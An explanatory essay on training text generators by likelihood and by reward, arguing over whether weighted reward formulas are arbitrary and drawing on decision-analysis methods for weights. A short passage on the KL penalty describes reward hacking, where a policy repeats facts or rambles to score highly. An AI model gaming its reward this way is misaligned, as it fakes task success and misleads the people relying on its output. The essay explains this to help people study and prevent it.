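# Hand-designed rewards and constraints taken from data: how arbitrary is the goal given to a text generator?

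## How text generators are trained, by likelihood and by reward

A text generator is a program that produces text, such as a translation, a summary or an answer to a question. Engineers train these programs in two ways, usually one after the other. Likelihood training adjusts the program to make human-written texts more probable. Reward training has the program write its own texts, gives each one a numerical score called the reward, and adjusts the program to make high-scoring texts more probable. A developer who wants a text to be both complete and short needs a formula that combines the two aims into one number. Hoang, Calapodescu and Dymetman (2018), in *Moment Matching Training for Neural Machine Translation*, objected that inventing such a formula can be arbitrary, and proposed that people choose only what to measure and let the training data determine the rest.

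### One token at a time

A generator works with tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. Given an input x, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one according to those probabilities, appends it, and computes fresh probabilities for the next position. It stops when it draws an end marker. The probability of a complete output y, made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, is therefore a product:

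p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The program chooses one token at a time, but multiplying the probabilities of its choices gives a probability for every text it could write, and these probabilities add up to one. Reward training comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that, for text, the policy can be treated as a probability distribution over complete sequences. "Policy" has that meaning from here on.

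In one simple text-generation task, a program receives a list of facts about a restaurant and describes the place in a sentence or two. *The E2E Dataset* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2017) presents about 50,000 examples of this task, with three to eight facts in each list and about eight human descriptions per list. The crowd workers who wrote the descriptions saw the facts as pictures instead of words. One list concerns Loch Fyne, a family-friendly French restaurant where a meal costs less than £20. One worker called it "perfect on the wallet", and another described the French food as wine and cheese.

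A program can fail at this task by leaving out a fact, adding a false one or repeating itself. People fail at it too. The workers could skip whatever seemed unimportant, and when Novikova and colleagues checked 50 descriptions against their lists, 22% omitted something and 18% contained something extra.

### Likelihood training

The standard way to train a generator is to minimise the cross-entropy on reference texts, meaning texts that people wrote for the given inputs. For one reference text the cross-entropy is

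L = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each term gets smaller as the generator gives the reference's next token a higher probability. The sum of the terms is the negative logarithm of the product above, so lowering the sum makes the whole reference text more probable.

No term in this sum refers to omission or repetition, which are properties of a finished text. Cross-entropy weights errors by how improbable they make the reference, regardless of how much they matter to readers. Suppose every reference follows "Cotto serves English food" with Cotto's location. A generator that gives the full stop a 10% chance at that point will leave out the location one time in ten, and this adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, to the loss. If the generator then splits its probability evenly between "by the river" and "near the river", this adds about 0.69, although readers would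 accept either phrase.

In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) described a further difficulty, which they called exposure bias. The generator is trained only to continue text written by people, but in use it continues its own text, including its mistakes, which it has not been trained to recover from.

Likelihood training is still sound in principle. Cross-entropy is lowest when the generator's distribution equals the distribution that produced the data, and such a generator would omit and repeat as often as people do. Real generators fall short of this because their capacity and training data are limited. They also reproduce the patterns in their reference texts, including omissions, as the restaurant task shows. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, counted the facts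 that a generator added, missed or got wrong and divided by the number of facts in the input. A plain generator trained by likelihood missed 15.8% of the facts, while additions and wrong values together came to under 0.2%. They then corrected the fact lists in the training data so that each list matched its description, and retrained the same generator with the same loss. Omissions dropped to 0.6%. Most of the omissions therefore came from the data, and correcting the data removed them without a change of objective.

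*Neural Pipeline for Zero-Shot Data-to-Text Generation* (2022) also describes a model that had to order the facts itself and tended to repeat them, especially on the restaurant data.

A feature is any measurable property of an output. One example is the number of words, and another is a function φ(y) that equals 1 if the description omits a fact and 0 if it does not. The expected feature, which statisticians call a moment, is the average value of φ over a dataset or over all of a model's outputs, weighted by their probability. In the 50 descriptions that Novikova and colleagues checked, the expected value of the omission feature was 0.22. A figure like 0.22 can only describe a collection of texts or a distribution over them, because this feature is either 0 or 1 for a single description.

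### Reward training

In reward training, the policy samples a complete text y, a scoring rule gives it a reward R(y), and training adjusts the policy's parameters to increase the average reward. The scoring rule can be any program and need not be a smooth function of the parameters, because the method never differentiates it.

What it differentiates is the probability of each text. The average reward is the sum, over all possible texts, of p(y) R(y). When the parameters change, R(y) stays put and only p(y) moves, so the gradient, the direction of steepest increase, is the sum of R(y) ∇p(y). Since ∇p(y) equals p(y) ∇log p(y), this becomes an average over the policy's own outputs:

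gradient of the average reward = E[R(y) ∇ log p(y)]

The formula is the policy gradient. To apply it, a training step samples some outputs and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. Hoang and colleagues compare this update with the one for cross-entropy, which is ∇ log p(y) with y taken from the data. In reward training, y is sampled from the policy instead, and the gradient is multiplied by R(y). The data affect this update only if R refers to them.

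A toy example with invented numbers shows the effect. The input is that Cotto serves English food and is by the river, and the policy can choose from only three descriptions.

| Description | Probability at the start | Reward | Push | Probability after some training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotto serves English food by the river. | 0.20 | 1 | +0.090 | 0.60 |
| Cotto serves English food. | 0.70 | 0.5 | −0.035 | 0.34 |
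| Cotto serves English food in the city centre. | 0.10 | 0 | −0.055 | 0.06 |

At the start the average reward is 0.55. If the policy keeps one adjustable score per description and converts the scores into probabilities, the gradient for each score is the description's probability times its reward minus the average, with the subtraction done first. The incomplete description's score falls even though its reward is positive, because that reward, 0.5, is below average. Practical systems subtract an average explicitly, which makes the gradient estimates less noisy without changing the expected gradient. The widely used algorithm GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) averages the rewards of a group of outputs that the policy generated for the same input.

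Whoever wrote the scoring rule chose to give an incomplete description a score of 0.5. If they had chosen 0.9, the incomplete description would have become more probable at first, because its score would have been above the average.

Reward training can only reinforce text that the generator actually produces. Ranzato and colleagues could not get it to work from a random starting point within a reasonable time, so they started with a generator trained by likelihood, as developers still do. Clay and colleagues measured the same dependence in current models by rewarding them for producing one particular film quotation. A model that already produced it in about 3.5% of its outputs made no progress for about 40 steps, then learned to produce it reliably. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. Giving partial credit for close attempts could overcome this problem.

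### The KL penalty and reward hacking

Training on reward alone does nothing to preserve qualities that the reward does not measure. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) explains that if one output has the highest reward, the best possible policy writes that output every time. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, a policy that varies among them and one that always repeats the same one are equally good under the objective. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) reports that optimised generators had produced texts that raised the average reward but were no longer coherent or fluent.

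The usual remedy ties the policy to the base model, the generator as it stood before reward training. It relies on the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For a policy π and a base model a,

KL(π ‖ a) = the sum over all y of π(y) log (π(y) / a(y))

which is zero only when the two are equal. In the table, the divergence of the later policy from the starting one is 0.38 with natural logarithms. Measured in the opposite direction it is 0.34, which is why the KL divergence does not count as a true distance.

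Subtracting a multiple of this quantity from the average reward gives the objective E[R(y)] − β KL(π ‖ a), where the second term is the KL penalty and β sets its strength. The later policy in the table has an average reward of 0.77. With β = 0.1 its total is about 0.73, higher than the base model's 0.55, which has no penalty subtracted. With β = 1 its total falls to about 0.39, because the penalty for moving that far from the base model outweighs the gain in reward.

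The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this penalty the most popular safeguard of its kind as of 2026. However, Dymetman notes that some recent work drops it as needlessly conservative for models that write out long chains of reasoning, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also lists recent models trained without it.

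The KL penalty is partly meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy scores highly on the stated reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. For example, a restaurant describer that gets a point for every fact it mentions, with no penalty for length, could state each fact three times. Clay and colleagues had to guard against a similar problem. Their reward for the film quotation checked only whether the words appeared somewhere in the output, so they added a length penalty because a policy could otherwise ramble until the words appeared. The KL penalty limits such behaviour by keeping the policy's output close to what the base model would plausibly have written. It does not correct the reward, and a policy trained with a small enough β can still exploit the flaw.

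### From one evaluation score to several rewards

The first rewards for text generators were scores that researchers already used to evaluate them. Ranzato and colleagues trained generators on BLEU, which measures how many of an output's short word sequences also occur in a reference translation, and on ROUGE-2, which measures how many of a reference's word pairs appear in the output. Likelihood training gave a BLEU of 17.7 for translation and a ROUGE-2 of 13.0 for summarisation. Training on the scores themselves raised these to 20.7 and 16.2. The gains were limited to the score used as the reward. A summariser trained on ROUGE-2 had a BLEU of 5.8, compared with 8.2 for one trained by likelihood.

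A higher score did not always mean a better text. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) mentions a translation system whose BLEU gains from reinforcement learning did not show up when people judged the output. On the restaurant task, a better text could even score lower. In *Char2char Generation with Reranking for the E2E NLG Challenge*, Agarwal, Dymetman and Gaussier (2018) trained a model by likelihood to write the descriptions and found that its main fault was leaving things out. When they added a step that chose more complete descriptions from its candidates, the BLEU score fell from 0.667 to 0.653. The human references also left things out, so a score based on resemblance to them gave little credit for completeness.

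Developers of current language models rarely rely on one such score. The report on the language model *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes simple rules and test cases for tasks with checkable answers, a language model that judges harder tasks against a written list of criteria, and length penalties that vary with how much reasoning the model should do. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), a model writes its own criteria for a good answer and earns a reward for meeting them. The model could earn this reward by writing trivial criteria, so the designers added a reward for correct format, making the total reward a weighted sum of three terms. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that most work with multiple rewards, such as those for accuracy, format, length and bugs in code, simply adds them up and trains on the total.

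## The argument that inventing a reward is arbitrary

Hoang and colleagues made their case against invented rewards in a few paragraphs, while explaining how reinforcement learning differs from feature matching, their own method, which trains a generator to bring its expected features into line with those of the data. Their reasoning has four premises:

1. Reward training needs one number per output, so a developer with several aims must combine them into one number.
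2. The task does not single out a formula for combining them.
3. A policy that maximises the chosen formula need not resemble the training data.
4. If people choose only the features, and the data determine how training uses them, then the choice of features is the only arbitrary step.

They concluded that feature matching leaves less to the developer's invention. Their wording was cautious: inventing a formula "can be a rather arbitrary process".

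### Omissions, additions and repetitions

Their example is a generator that should not omit, add or repeat facts. They took these three errors from Agarwal and Dymetman (2017), *A surprisingly effective out-of-the-box char2char model*, in which two people checked 100 restaurant descriptions that a program had generated from lists of facts. Of these, 49 omitted something and none added anything. One checker found three repetitions and the other found two. A description could contain more than one kind of error. For example, the program called a restaurant named Strada "a moderately priced fast food restaurant in the moderate price range", but left out that it had a low customer rating and was not child-friendly.

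Premise 1 follows from how reward training works. The policy gradient multiplies each update by R(y), so R(y) has to be a number. Outside reward training, developers can sometimes do without one. Agarwal and colleagues wanted to choose among finished descriptions by both completeness and probability without setting weights, so they used an ordered rule. They picked the most probable description from which a second program exactly reconstructed the list of facts, or the most probable description overall if there was none. Such a rule can choose from a list, but it does not measure how much better one description is than another, which the policy gradient needs. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same constraint in current language models, which must balance correctness, format, fluency, safety and user preference. It treats aims with no common measure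 as the normal case for general-purpose models.

For premise 2, suppose one description omits a fact and another repeats two facts. A formula that subtracts one point per error gives the description with the omission a higher score. A formula that subtracts three points for each omission or addition and one for each repetition gives the description with the repetitions a higher score. A formula that gives one point to flawless descriptions and zero to the rest scores the two equally. All three are reasonable readings of the instruction to avoid omissions, additions and repetitions.

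However, all three formulas give their highest score to a flawless description, so the choice between them matters only when the generator cannot produce one. Agarwal and Dymetman's checkers found a perfect description among the program's 20 most probable outputs for about 70 of the 100 lists. Any of the three formulas would have selected a perfect description for those lists, but the selection could depend on the formula for the other 30 or so. With other sets of aims, there may be no flawless output. For example, the shortest possible text will not be the most informative. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) points out that several rewards generally have no common maximum, and calls the weighted sum the dominant practical workaround.

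Premise 3 is true of some rewards and not others. A policy that maximises BLEU, for example, must resemble the human references at least in its short word sequences. A formula that only counts errors does not require this resemblance. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, give the example of a model that learns to avoid toxic text by producing a single nonsensical, non-toxic sequence.

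### The best output or the right distribution

Hoang and colleagues also objected to reward training because it favours a policy that always writes the highest-scoring output, whereas feature matching aims for a distribution whose average feature values match those of the data. They thought this made reward training a strange way to train a general language model, which must be able to produce many different texts. They were less sure about translation, since each sentence arguably has a single best translation. Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, later called the two goals "RL-as-optimization" and "RL-as-sampling".

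Some requirements make sense only for a distribution. Khalifa and colleagues wanted half of a model's texts to mention female characters. Suppose that a text earns r₁ if it mentions one and r₀ if it does not, and that a share s of the texts do. The average reward is then

s r₁ + (1 − s) r₀

The best share is 100% if r₁ is larger and 0% if r₀ is larger. If they are equal, every share is equally good. No choice of r₁ and r₀ makes 50% the only best share.

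The KL penalty weakens this contrast. Korbak and colleagues proved that the policy that maximises average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model a is

p(y) = a(y) e^{r(y)/β} / Z

where r(y) is the reward and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the earlier Cotto example, with β = 1, the formula gives the complete, incomplete and false descriptions probabilities of 0.30, 0.64 and 0.06, compared with 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10 in the base model. Without the penalty, the best policy writes the complete description every time. Reward training with a KL penalty therefore also has a target distribution, which stays connected to the training data through the base model. Korbak and colleagues still saw a difference. The developer does not choose this target directly, because it is a by-product of the reward and of β, which they described as lacking a clear meaning.

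Output can become too narrow even when there is nothing to combine. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) studies models that write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check them. The reward is 1 for a correct proof and 0 for an incorrect one, which is hardly arbitrary. Yet models trained on such rewards often lose diversity, and a hard theorem may need an unusual proof. The researchers took the base model's own distribution, removed the incorrect proofs and kept the relative probabilities of the correct ones. They then trained models to approximate this target, with a setting that trades the chance that one attempt succeeds against the chance that at least one of many does. At low values of this setting, their models did better than every other method compared at proving a theorem at least once in 256 attempts. A sound reward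 can therefore still produce a narrow policy, so whether this objection holds does not depend on the four premises.

### A milder version of the argument

Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman restated the argument as a matter of degree in another 2019 paper, *Global Autoregressive Models for Data-Efficient Sequence Learning*. They conceded that giving a model a list of useful features "might look too easy and suspicious". But they argued that reinforcement learning usually gives the model an entire reward, "a very strong form of prior knowledge". A list of features is a weaker form, because the data determine how much each feature counts.

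The developers' experiments used strings of 30 zeros and ones, each containing a particular pattern. They gave the model one feature that detected the pattern and four that were irrelevant or nearly so, without indicating which one mattered. In one run, the fitted weight for the detector was −10.1, a heavy penalty for strings without the pattern, while the other four weights were between −0.15 and 0.

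However, they had included a detector for the exact pattern that generated the data, which they acknowledged was an extreme form of prior knowledge. As a milder example, they suggested using the length of a string and the square of its length. A model that matches the averages of these two features reproduces the mean and variance of length in the data, and the developer needs to know only that length might matter. How much a developer assumes therefore depends on which features they choose.

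This version is easier to defend than premise 4, under which choosing features is the only arbitrary step. Hoang and colleagues made other choices by hand in their experiments, including a factor of 0.5 that balanced feature matching against likelihood training. They reported, however, that changing this factor made little difference.

### Three meanings of "arbitrary"

Hoang and colleagues did not define "arbitrary", and the word can express at least three different complaints about a reward formula.

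One complaint, premise 2, is that the formula is underdetermined because many formulas fit the stated aims equally well. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, explains that this matters because an institution will struggle to justify an outcome that depends on which of several equally defensible models it happens to use. A developer could answer by giving a reason that singles out one formula, or by showing that all the reasonable formulas lead to the same policy.

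*MatrixReward* (2026) compares five rules for merging two sets of weights in its reward for open-ended writing. Their average scores across four benchmarks ranged from 59.98 to 63.02. The paper recommends the rule with the highest average, which adapts the mixture to each group of outputs, and says that theory cannot explain the settings of the additive rules. On one benchmark, though, an additive rule scored slightly higher than the recommended one, with 41.40 against 41.23. Test results can help a developer choose between formulas, but the developer still has to decide how much each test counts, and using a plain average is a decision to count them equally.

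Feature matching can also be called arbitrary, because many distributions can share the same expected features. A translator that matched only the length of the references could produce text of the right length with the wrong words. Hoang and colleagues said that matching a few features alone would be "doomed", and they relied on likelihood training to determine the rest.

Another complaint is that the result depends on convention, such as the unit of measurement. It arises from premise 1, because combining several aims means adding quantities that have no common unit. Suppose that a formula subtracts one point for each omitted fact and 0.1 points for each unit of length:

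| Description | Omitted facts | Score, length in words | Score, length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotto serves English food. | 1 | −1.4 | −3.6 |
| Cotto serves English food by the river. | 0 | −0.7 | −3.9 |

The complete description scores higher when the formula counts words, and the incomplete one scores higher when it counts characters, even though the texts and the aims are the same. The developer can prevent this reversal by converting the weight along with the unit, just as a shop changes its price labels when it switches from pounds to kilograms. The complaint therefore applies only to weights chosen without regard to units. Equal weights are a common example, since whether two weights are meaningfully equal depends on the scales they multiply.

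Developers often try to put their rewards on a common scale. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) uses three rewards that all run from 0 to 1, but this shared range did not make them equally influential. The paper first weighted them equally, then halved the weight for answering in the right language to keep that reward from dominating early training and reducing the model's use of evidence. *SAW* (2026) compares rewards by their coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves this ratio essentially unchanged, but adding one to every reward lowers it when the rewards are positive. The comparison therefore still depends on a convention about where the scale puts its zero.

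The most serious complaint is that a formula is ungrounded, meaning that no data could show it to be wrong. This goes further than premise 3, because a policy may differ from the training data while other evidence still counts for or against its reward. To refute the complaint, a developer needs to name a result that would lead them to reject the formula.

*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language models to produce process models, which are structured descriptions of how a process runs, and tried to favour particular qualities by weighting the parts of the reward 3:1:1. The weighting failed completely with a Llama model and worked only in part with a Qwen model. Training pushed the models towards simpler output even when the weights were meant to do the opposite. This is evidence that the formula was a poor way to get the qualities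 the researchers wanted, not that they were wrong to want them. It is therefore too strong to call most reward formulas ungrounded, but the criticism does apply to the priorities behind them.

### Arbitrary choices and value judgements

Whether that is a fault depends on the difference between an arbitrary choice and a value judgement. A choice is arbitrary if the person making it has no reason to prefer it to the alternatives. A value judgement is a decision about what matters, and there can be good reasons for it even when no measurement could settle it. For example, a developer might penalise omissions more heavily than repetitions because a family could turn up at Strada without knowing it is unsuitable for children, whereas a repeated price only wastes a few seconds.

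Economists disagree about the same issue when they combine health, education and income into a single index of well-being. *Optimizing Data-driven Weights In Multidimensional Indexes* (2025) lists arbitrary weights among the main drawbacks of such indices, particularly when the weights come only from the opinions of researchers or survey respondents. Decancq and Lugo, in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, see the weights as value judgements because they determine how much of one good can make up for a lack of another. They recommend that researchers choose weights with these trade-offs in mind, respect people's own preferences, and make the weights explicit so that the public can scrutinise them.

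A value judgement can answer the complaint that the aims underdetermine the reward, because it supplies a reason that the original list of aims lacked. The developer's concern for families rules out the formula that treats all errors alike, although it does not determine whether the penalty for an omission should be three points or four. A value judgement does not answer the complaint that the reward depends on convention. If a developer's preference between two descriptions reverses when the program counts characters instead of words, the weight never reflected a judgement about length.

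Data about what people write also can't refute a value judgement. The crowd workers who described restaurants sometimes left facts out. A developer can accept this and still want a generator that omits nothing, without contradiction, because developers often use rewards to improve on their data. So Premise 2 may be true even if the resulting formula isn't arbitrary. Hoang and colleagues' objection is strongest against weights that nobody has given a reason for.

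## What the weights in a combined reward mean

A developer who penalises omissions more heavily than repetitions still has to decide how much more heavily, and the weight records that decision. For omissions and repetitions, a weighted sum can take the form of a cost that training tries to reduce:

cost = w × omissions + repetitions

The reward is the same quantity with a minus sign. The weight w is the exchange rate between omitted facts and repetitions. With w = 3, leaving out one fact lowers the reward as much as three repetitions do. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) likewise defines a value trade-off as how much a person must gain on one objective to make up for a loss on another. A separate weight on repetitions would be redundant, because only the ratio of the two weights affects which text is best. Penalties of 6 per omitted fact and 2 per repetition rank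 texts exactly as penalties of 3 and 1 do.

### Three texts and two kinds of error

Suppose that a generator can produce only three descriptions of a restaurant:

| Text | Omissions | Repetitions | Cost if w = 1 | Cost if w = 1.5 | Cost if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A's penalty is 2w, B's is w + 2 and C's is always 3. A is best when w is below 1.5 and C is best when w is above 1.5, with a tie at 1.5. B is never best, because it beats A only if w is above 2 and beats C only if w is below 1.

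Yet B omits less than A and repeats less than C. In *Tradeoffs Under Certainty*, a chapter from a textbook they wrote in the 1970s, Keeney and Raiffa (2014) explain that a person can sometimes discard an option because another is better on every objective, but usually cannot maximise every objective at once. None of the texts here can be discarded that way. A developer could reasonably think B is the best compromise, but no value of w ranks it first.

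The reason is that a mixture of A and C does better than B. A generator that writes A half the time and C half the time averages one omission and 1.5 repetitions, as few omissions as B and fewer repetitions, so its average penalty is always lower than B's. That average is halfway between the penalties of A and C, so at least one of those texts has a penalty no higher than the mixture's, and therefore lower than B's. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an agent with the same problem. No set of linear weights could lead it to the policy its designers wanted, because that policy was not on the convex hull, the outer boundary of what the options and their mixtures can achieve.

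### Equal weights in unequal units

With equal weights (w = 1), A wins with a cost of 2. If each text has six sentences and the developer records repetitions as a share of the sentences, the costs become 2 for A, 1.33 for B and 0.5 for C, so C wins. The weights are still equal, but one omission now counts as much as six repetitions, as it would in the old formula with w = 6. As with the earlier choice between words and characters, equal weights have no definite meaning until the developer has fixed the units.

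One possible solution is to scale both features to between 0 and 1 by dividing each by its highest value among the available texts. Omissions go up to two and repetitions up to three, so the penalty becomes omissions/2 + repetitions/3. A and C then tie at 1, and B has a penalty of 1.17.

This makes the result depend on texts that nobody would choose. If we add a text D that omits nothing and has six repetitions, it stretches the repetition scale from three to six, even though D is plainly worse than C. The penalty for A is still 1, but the penalty for C falls to 0.5, so C wins. If the added text has four omissions and no repetitions instead, the omission scale stretches, the penalty for A falls to 0.5, and A wins.

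A similar shift can happen during training if the developer divides each feature by its spread in the generator's recent outputs. As omissions become rare, their spread shrinks, so the penalty for one omission equals the penalty for more repetitions than before, even though the weights haven't changed.

### Weights and ranges

Decision analysts, who help organisations choose between options with conflicting aims, have long dealt with this problem. They say a weight has to reflect both how far the options differ on a criterion and how much that difference matters. The British government manual *Multi-criteria analysis* gives the example of a car buyer who cares about price but has shortlisted five cars whose prices differ by only £200. Price should get a low weight in that choice, and probably a higher one if the difference were £2,000.

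The manual also describes a family choosing a toaster. The father cares most about even toasting, but his daughter points out that every toaster on their list toasts more evenly than average, so they differ little in evenness. The family therefore gives evenness 15 points out of 100 and gives 30 to price, which varies by £12.

Analysts usually obtain such weights by swing weighting. They ask people which improvement, from the worst available level of a criterion to the best, matters most. That swing gets 100 points, and people rate the other swings against it. For texts A, B and C, the developer would compare going from two omissions to none with going from three repetitions to none. If they give the first swing 100 points and the second 50, each omission lowers the score by 50 points and each repetition by about 16.7, so w = 3 and C scores highest. The developer does not have to decide how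 important omissions are in general, a question with no definite answer.

The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) says that inexperienced analysts often ask that general question anyway. People then give a criterion such as safety a very high weight because of its name, even if the options hardly differ in safety. The guide calls this "not a valid approach".

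Even with good methods, people adjust their weights too little. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges and found that people changed their weights by less than the theory requires. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three ways of asking for weights. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports Fischer's results on an index that is 1 if people adjust fully for the range and 0 if they ignore it. Participants scored 0.12 when they rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when they made explicit trade-offs between criteria.

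Monat shows how this can lead to a bad choice. A car buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. On each criterion, the worst car scores 0 and the best scores 10. The cheapest car, a Cavalier, wins with a total of 7.0, although it saves at most $200 and scores 0 on the other three criteria. Fully adjusting the weights for the ranges cuts the weight on price to 0.179, and the most expensive car, an Accord, wins by about 8.2 to 1.8. An adjustment of 0.62, the level that Fischer found for swing weighting, cuts the weight on price only to 0.507, and the Cavalier still wins by 5.07 to 4.94.

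Monat's remedy is to fix the ends of each scale in advance, using the best and worst values the buyer can imagine instead of those on the shortlist. People can then use the importance weights that come naturally to them. A developer could do the same with a text generator by scoring a text 0 if it states none of the facts and 1 if it states all of them, whatever the generator currently produces. An extra text such as D would no longer change the winner. But the developer would still have to choose the ends of the scales, and that choice affects the exchange rate.

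Developers of language models also describe weights as measures of importance. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model that takes weights for aims such as helpfulness and harmlessness in its prompt. The paper calls the weights the "relative importance" of each reward, and they add up to 1 so that people can read them as percentages. Each reward is also scaled to run from roughly 0 to 1. With weights of 50% each, a gain of 0.1 in the helpfulness score makes up for a loss of 0.1 in the harmlessness score. The two aims can still differ in their influence on the total. If a model's answers ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 in helpfulness but only from 0.8 to 0.9 in harmlessness, helpfulness would account for most of the differences in the total.

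### Why a weighted sum leads to extremes

Better-chosen units and ranges cannot solve a further problem, which comes from averaging. Let φ(y) be the list of features of an output y, and let the reward be the weighted sum w·φ(y), in which w now stands for a list of weights. The average reward of a policy π is

sum over y of π(y) w·φ(y) = w·m, where m = sum over y of π(y) φ(y)

Here m is the list of the policy's expected features. An average cannot exceed the highest number in it, so the best policy produces only the highest-scoring output or, if several tie, any mixture of them.

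The expected features that policies can achieve form the convex hull of the points φ(y). A weighted sum of the features reaches its maximum at a corner of this shape, or along a whole edge or face. For the three restaurant texts, the shape is a triangle. B is one of its corners, but it has the lowest weighted sum of the three texts when w is between 1 and 2.

Suppose people wrote many descriptions of the same restaurant and 10% of them omit a fact. No set of weights can make 10% the only optimal omission rate, because a mixture of texts never scores higher on average than the best text in it. If the best text with an omission ties with the best text without one, a rate of 10% is optimal, but so are 0% and 100%. The same limit applied to the single-feature reward in the earlier example, where half of a model's texts should mention female characters.

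The weights can narrow the choice of policy to an edge, but they cannot pick a point on it. Research on multi-objective reinforcement learning can seem to contradict this. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) repeats the standard warning that weighted sums find only part of the Pareto set, which contains every policy that cannot improve on one objective without getting worse on another. It still uses weighted sums, on the grounds that the set of achievable averages is convex when all stationary policies are allowed, so every policy in the Pareto set maximises some weighted sum. Both statements are correct. An even mixture of A and C maximises the weighted sum with w = 1.5, but so do A alone, C alone and every other mixture of the two.

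The result applies to each input separately. Across many inputs, a weighted sum could still produce an overall omission rate of 10% if leaving out a fact gave the highest reward for one list of facts in ten, perhaps because those lists were long and the reward penalised length. The best policy would then always omit something from those lists and never from the others. People, by contrast, can disagree about what to leave out when they describe the same restaurant. Training might also happen to stop when the rate was 10%, but then the stopping time would have determined the rate.

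### Products, gates and thresholds

A weighted sum trades any two criteria at the same rate in every case. The Government Analysis Function's guide says that this is valid only if the trade-off between any two criteria does not depend on a third. It advises analysts to watch for people who answer a question about a trade-off with "it depends". This can easily happen in text generation. Someone might accept two repetitions to avoid an omission if the repeated facts are true, but not if the generator invented them. The trade-off between omissions and repetitions then depends on a third criterion, additions.

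Other formulas use exchange rates that vary, and they can choose differently among the same three texts:

| Rule | A | B | C | Best text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest weighted sum, w = 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | A |
| Smallest "largest error", with each omission counting 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | B |
| Highest product, (2 − omissions) × (3 − repetitions) | 0 | 1 | 0 | B |
| Gate: no omissions, then fewest repetitions | rejected | rejected | 3 | C |
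| Threshold: at most one omission, then fewest repetitions | rejected | 2 | 3 | B |

The "largest error" rule is a version of what *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) calls Chebyshev scalarisation. It measures how far an option is from an ideal on each objective, multiplies each distance by a weight, and keeps only the largest result. If the ideal is no errors, B is best whenever an omission counts for more than one repetition but less than three.

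When the reward is a product, the value of fixing one error depends on the number of errors of the other kind. Removing an omission from B raises its product by 1, because B is one repetition short of the limit of three. If B had no repetitions, removing the omission would raise the product by 3. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a related method, which applies a product to a policy's average results. The method is equivalent to a weighted sum whose weights keep changing, with an objective getting more weight when its result is close to a reference point for poor performance. In theory, it can reach compromises that no fixed weights can.

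However, moving a scale's zero point can change the ranking when scores are multiplied, but not when they are added. If the limits are ten omissions and ten repetitions instead of two and three, the products are 80 for A, 72 for B and 70 for C, so A wins. A developer who replaces a sum with a product therefore has to choose the zero points as carefully as the weights.

A gate or threshold sets an extreme exchange rate. Under a limit of one omission, the first omission carries no penalty, but no reduction in repetitions can make up for a second. Such rules suit requirements that must be met regardless of other benefits. *Multi-criteria analysis* suggests that people who toast bread of varying thickness might reject every toaster with a fixed slot, whatever its other merits. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* shows how a threshold can go wrong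 when an agent applies it one action at a time. The agent chose the fastest action among those whose average result met the threshold on the first objective, although another policy would have given it a better outcome overall.

That failure is related to a general problem with non-linear formulas. Many reinforcement learning algorithms rely on adding up the rewards from successive steps, which no longer works when a non-linear formula is applied to the totals. A text generator that gets one reward for each finished text avoids this problem, because the scoring program can count all the errors first and then apply any formula.

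These formulas can make B the best text, but they cannot make 10% the only optimal omission rate, because the best policy writes only the highest-scoring outputs, whatever formula produces R(y). An objective that favours a rate of 10% has to be a non-linear function of the policy's average omission rate, such as its squared difference from 0.1. Feature matching uses objectives of this kind.

### Changes that make no difference

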